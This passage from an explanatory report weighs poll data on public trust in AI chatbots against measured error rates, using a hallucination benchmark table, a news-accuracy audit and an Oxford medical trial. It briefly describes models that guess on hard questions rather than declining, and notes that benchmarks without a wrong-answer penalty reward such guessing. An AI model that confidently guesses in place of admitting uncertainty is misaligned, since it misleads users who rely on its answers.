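NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence in it. People who trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a single poll can't separate the two effects. If experience does build trust, national polls will show trust rising as more people try chatbots, even if the chatbots have not improved.

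Many people are probably also thinking of something other than accuracy when a pollster mentions AI. They can worry about its effect on jobs and still believe what a chatbot tells them. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that 47% of under-30s thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Yet in NORC's poll, 55% of under-30s had at least some trust in information from AI, slightly more than the 50% among people over 60.

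### Low trust and heavy use

In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 51% of Americans used AI for research, and 21% trusted its information at least most of the time. So at least 30% used it for research without trusting its information most of the time.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) covers riskier questions. In one week in May, 28% of adults used a chatbot for information about a symptom or medicine, and 21% did so for money or taxes. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate, so at least 12% of adults asked a medical question without that level of trust. The organisation released the poll for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, but these results are not favourable to the industry.

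Convenience explains much of this. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports that people who use chatbots for health are more likely to call them convenient than accurate (nearly half versus 18%, according to Healthcare Dive). In KFF's poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said that wanting quick advice was a major reason. As major reasons, 19% cited being unable to afford a doctor or other provider, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, problems that lowering trust in AI would not solve.

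People who use chatbots heavily but have little trust in them are not necessarily making a mistake. They can use a chatbot to get ideas or find search terms, then check whatever matters. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health, and that 95% of these users find the information at least somewhat helpful. Many use it to prepare for or understand medical care, for example to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (22% of all adults) or to understand lab results (20%). But 15% of adults use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer could keep them from seeing the doctor who would correct it.

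Attitudes seem to affect whether people use AI. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Those groups differ in other ways too, but a campaign that makes people anxious about AI might reduce their use of it without making them more careful when they do use it.

### How often people say they check

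In the Washington AI Network poll, 15% said they always check AI answers against another source and 18% said they do so most of the time, while 11% rarely check and 9% never do. The press release concludes that fewer than a third of users check consistently. But the poll found that a third of adults had never used a chatbot, so these percentages look like shares of all adults rather than of chatbot users. If so, about half of users say they check always or most of the time.

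Frequent users check answers more often than others but also act on more unchecked ones. Among daily users, 34% said they always check, more than twice the share in the whole sample. Yet 58% of the heaviest users had acted on an unchecked answer in the past week, compared with about a quarter of all adults. Under the checking rule described earlier, someone who asks three questions a day, or about 20 a week, should leave most of the answers unchecked, so acting on one unchecked answer is weak evidence of how careful they are.

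The Reuters Institute asked how often people who get news from a chatbot click through to the original source. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they did so always or often, which is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news. The national figures range from 1% in the UK to 8% in South Korea, but much of that difference reflects how many people use chatbots for news. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story.

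The Reuters Institute warns that people may overstate such habits. In the experiment on links described earlier, participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one.

In a KFF poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later consulted a doctor or other provider. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI and 21% had asked without following up, which is more than half of those who asked. That isn't necessarily overreliance, because a correct answer to a minor question may be all they needed. In a later KFF poll, most people who use AI or social media for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false. In an earlier one, half of the people who used AI were not confident that they could do so with chatbots. The questions and groups differ somewhat, so it isn't certain that confidence has risen.

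None of these polls asked whether people checked the answers that were wrong, which matters more than the share they checked.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, launched with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Models may decline to answer, and they lose points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that tests without such a penalty reward models for attempting every question. It reported that all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

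The company calculates its "hallucination rate" by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finding the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The table gives some published rates.

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20, then the lowest | April 2026 | 17% |
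| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | September 2026 | 92% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 51% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October 2026 | 4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

To see what the range from 4% to 59% means for a user, suppose that two chatbots each get 70 questions in 100 right. The one with a rate of 4% gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12. About one in 60 of the answers users receive from the first chatbot is wrong, compared with one in five from the second. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the invented poster campaign would, on balance,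 help users of the second chatbot and harm users of the first.

A model can have a low rate without being knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, probably doesn't know much, but it has one of the lowest rates at 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to. Accuracy is measured separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest at 79%.

These are expert questions, and the public mostly asks easier ones, so error rates on those should be lower. But the models people use are often not the ones at the top of the table. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. About AI summaries above search results, 60% of adults, many of them the same people, said they read them, and 10% weren't sure whether they did. Few people know which model wrote an answer, let alone what effort level its makers had set. Gemini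 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

### News and medical questions

The error rate also depends on the subject and on who is asking. In mid-2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources cited, and major problems of accuracy in 20%.

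Whether the public trusts such answers too little depends on which problems make an answer unreliable. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the hypothetical warning does more good than harm only when fewer than 60% of answers are acceptable. If only accuracy problems count, 80% of the answers were acceptable, and the warning would have done more harm than good. If every significant problem counts, only 55% were acceptable, and the warning would have helped. The journalists also judged strictly, since a missing source may not mislead a reader. The companies have since replaced the models, so the figures describe the systems people used in 2025.

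For medical questions, a model's own accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

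When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out details the model needed and sometimes ignored its correct suggestions.

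In this trial, people who went without AI did no worse than those who used it. A poll finding that 18% of non-users trust AI on health therefore does not necessarily show that the public is far too sceptical, even though the system is right 95% of the time. A warning to be careful would not have helped the people who used AI, since their main difficulty was describing the problem and recognising the useful part of the reply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

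### How quickly a message goes out of date

A campaign takes months to write, test and book, and it may run for months more. Luxembourg's ran from April to June. A health service might have begun work in April 2026 on a poster to appear from October to December. In April, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. By the end of November, the highest accuracy was 79% and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%. The company revised the benchmark in between, which may explain some of the change.

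In the same period OpenAI followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, about one new model every ten weeks. A three-month campaign is therefore likely to overlap with at least one OpenAI release, even without counting preparation time. The FDA took three years to rewrite its advice on fish, which was fast enough for a warning about mercury. Surveys are also slow compared with the releases, since Pew did its interviews for *Americans and AI 2026* in February and published the results in June.

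Progress is also uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed about half as often as the model before it, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate was eight points higher. A poster saying that chatbots now admit when they don't know would have been more accurate for OpenAI's users in September than in November. For users of Gemini 4 Argon, it would have been accurate throughout that period.

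A warning may still be useful after a better model appears, because many people use free versions, older tools at work or search summaries, which may improve later than the best models. The error rate the public encounters, which no organisation measures regularly, probably falls more slowly than the best published rate.

### Does the public trust AI too little, or check too little?

These figures could be read as showing that the public underrates AI and that further warnings now do more harm than good. Roughly a quarter of Americans think they can hardly ever trust information from AI, which is too pessimistic about any leading model on everyday questions. Distrust is strongest among people who have never used AI, 43% of whom told NORC that they had no trust in it at all. Warnings can prevent few wrong decisions among people who never use chatbots, but may put some of them off a tool that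 would help. The Oxford trial suggests that how much they lose depends on what they use instead.

The other reading is that rarer errors are more dangerous. Someone who asks ten questions a day will meet an error daily, on average, if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only every five days if it is wrong 2% of the time. When errors are that rare, they may stop checking, as with the false alarms in the road-salting experiments. The finding that 58% of heavy users had acted on an unchecked answer fits both this reading and the checking rule.

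In most of the experiments on AI advice described earlier, people already accepted around half or more of the wrong answers, so that share could at most roughly double even if they stopped checking altogether. If the AI's error rate falls by more than half, people will therefore accept fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than before, however careless they become.

The total harm from AI errors could still rise if people ask many more questions, and use is growing quickly. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 34%. People may also bring more important questions to a system that rarely fails them, so that each remaining error does more harm.

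The surveys support the first reading most strongly for people who don't use AI, and they can't rule out the second for people who use it all day. To decide between the two for regular users, researchers would need to record what users ask, whether each answer is right, and what users do next. A polling organisation could recruit people willing to share their chats and pay experts to grade the answers. At an error rate of 2%, the experts would have to grade about 25,000 answers to find 500 wrong ones, or 25 from each of 1,000 people. Repeating the study every few months would also show whether people check less as errors become rarer.
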